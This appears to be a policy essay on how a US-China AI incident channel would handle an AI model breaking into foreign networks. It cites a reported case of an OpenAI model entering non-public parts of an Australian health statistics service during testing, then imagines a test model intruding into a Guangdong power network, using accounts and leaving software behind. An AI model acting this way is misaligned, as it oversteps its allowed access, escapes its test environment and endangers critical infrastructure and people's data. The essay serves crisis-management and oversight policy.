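OpenAI has said that in June 2026, during internal training and testing, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. EconoTimes reports that the company found no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. A similar accident in China could plausibly be the first occasion for using the channel.

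Suppose engineers at a power company in Guangdong find an intruder in their network, operating from rented US servers. They cannot tell whether it is a commercial AI model in a badly isolated test or an American military unit preparing to cut off the electricity. The California company testing the model has not noticed the intrusion, so Washington has nothing to report. Beijing could ask, but public descriptions of the channel mention only warnings, and Chinese officials may not know whether they can also use it to ask questions. If they cannot, the channel can't help until the company notices.

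Six hours later an engineer in California reads the test logs, sees Chinese addresses and shuts the model down. The company has to decide whom to tell, and its lawyers may want to wait a day to find out what the model accessed. A rule that required a first call within an hour, and allowed the company to correct the details later, would settle whether to wait.

An American duty officer then has to decide whether the incident is serious. No lights have gone out, so a threshold based on damage would not require a warning. But the Chinese government may already be discussing how to retaliate. A threshold based on which networks the model entered would require a warning if it covered any power, water or hospital network in the other country.

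The officer's message should give the times of the intrusion, the addresses of the servers and the minute the company stopped the model, and state that nobody ordered the model to enter the servers. Engineers in Guangdong can compare the times with their own records. The most persuasive item would be a full list of the accounts the model had used and any software it had left behind. An intelligence agency that had ordered the intrusion would hate to send that list, because the Chinese would then lock it out. But it might send a partial list and keep one way in, so the list would be good evidence of an accident, though not proof.

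In Beijing, the message might reach a trade official who is asleep. It then has to reach the power company and the officers considering a response. A correct notice can stop at the wrong ministry, as Norway's notice to Russia of a 1995 rocket launch did. The public texts don't oblige anyone to forward or acknowledge the message.

If the message gets through, Chinese engineers can close the accounts, confirm that the intruder is gone and send back a list of anything the Americans missed. The two sides could then review the case at the next AI dialogue, much as their navies review a near-collision. If Beijing instead published the warning the next morning as proof of American carelessness, AI companies would be slower to report the next break-in.
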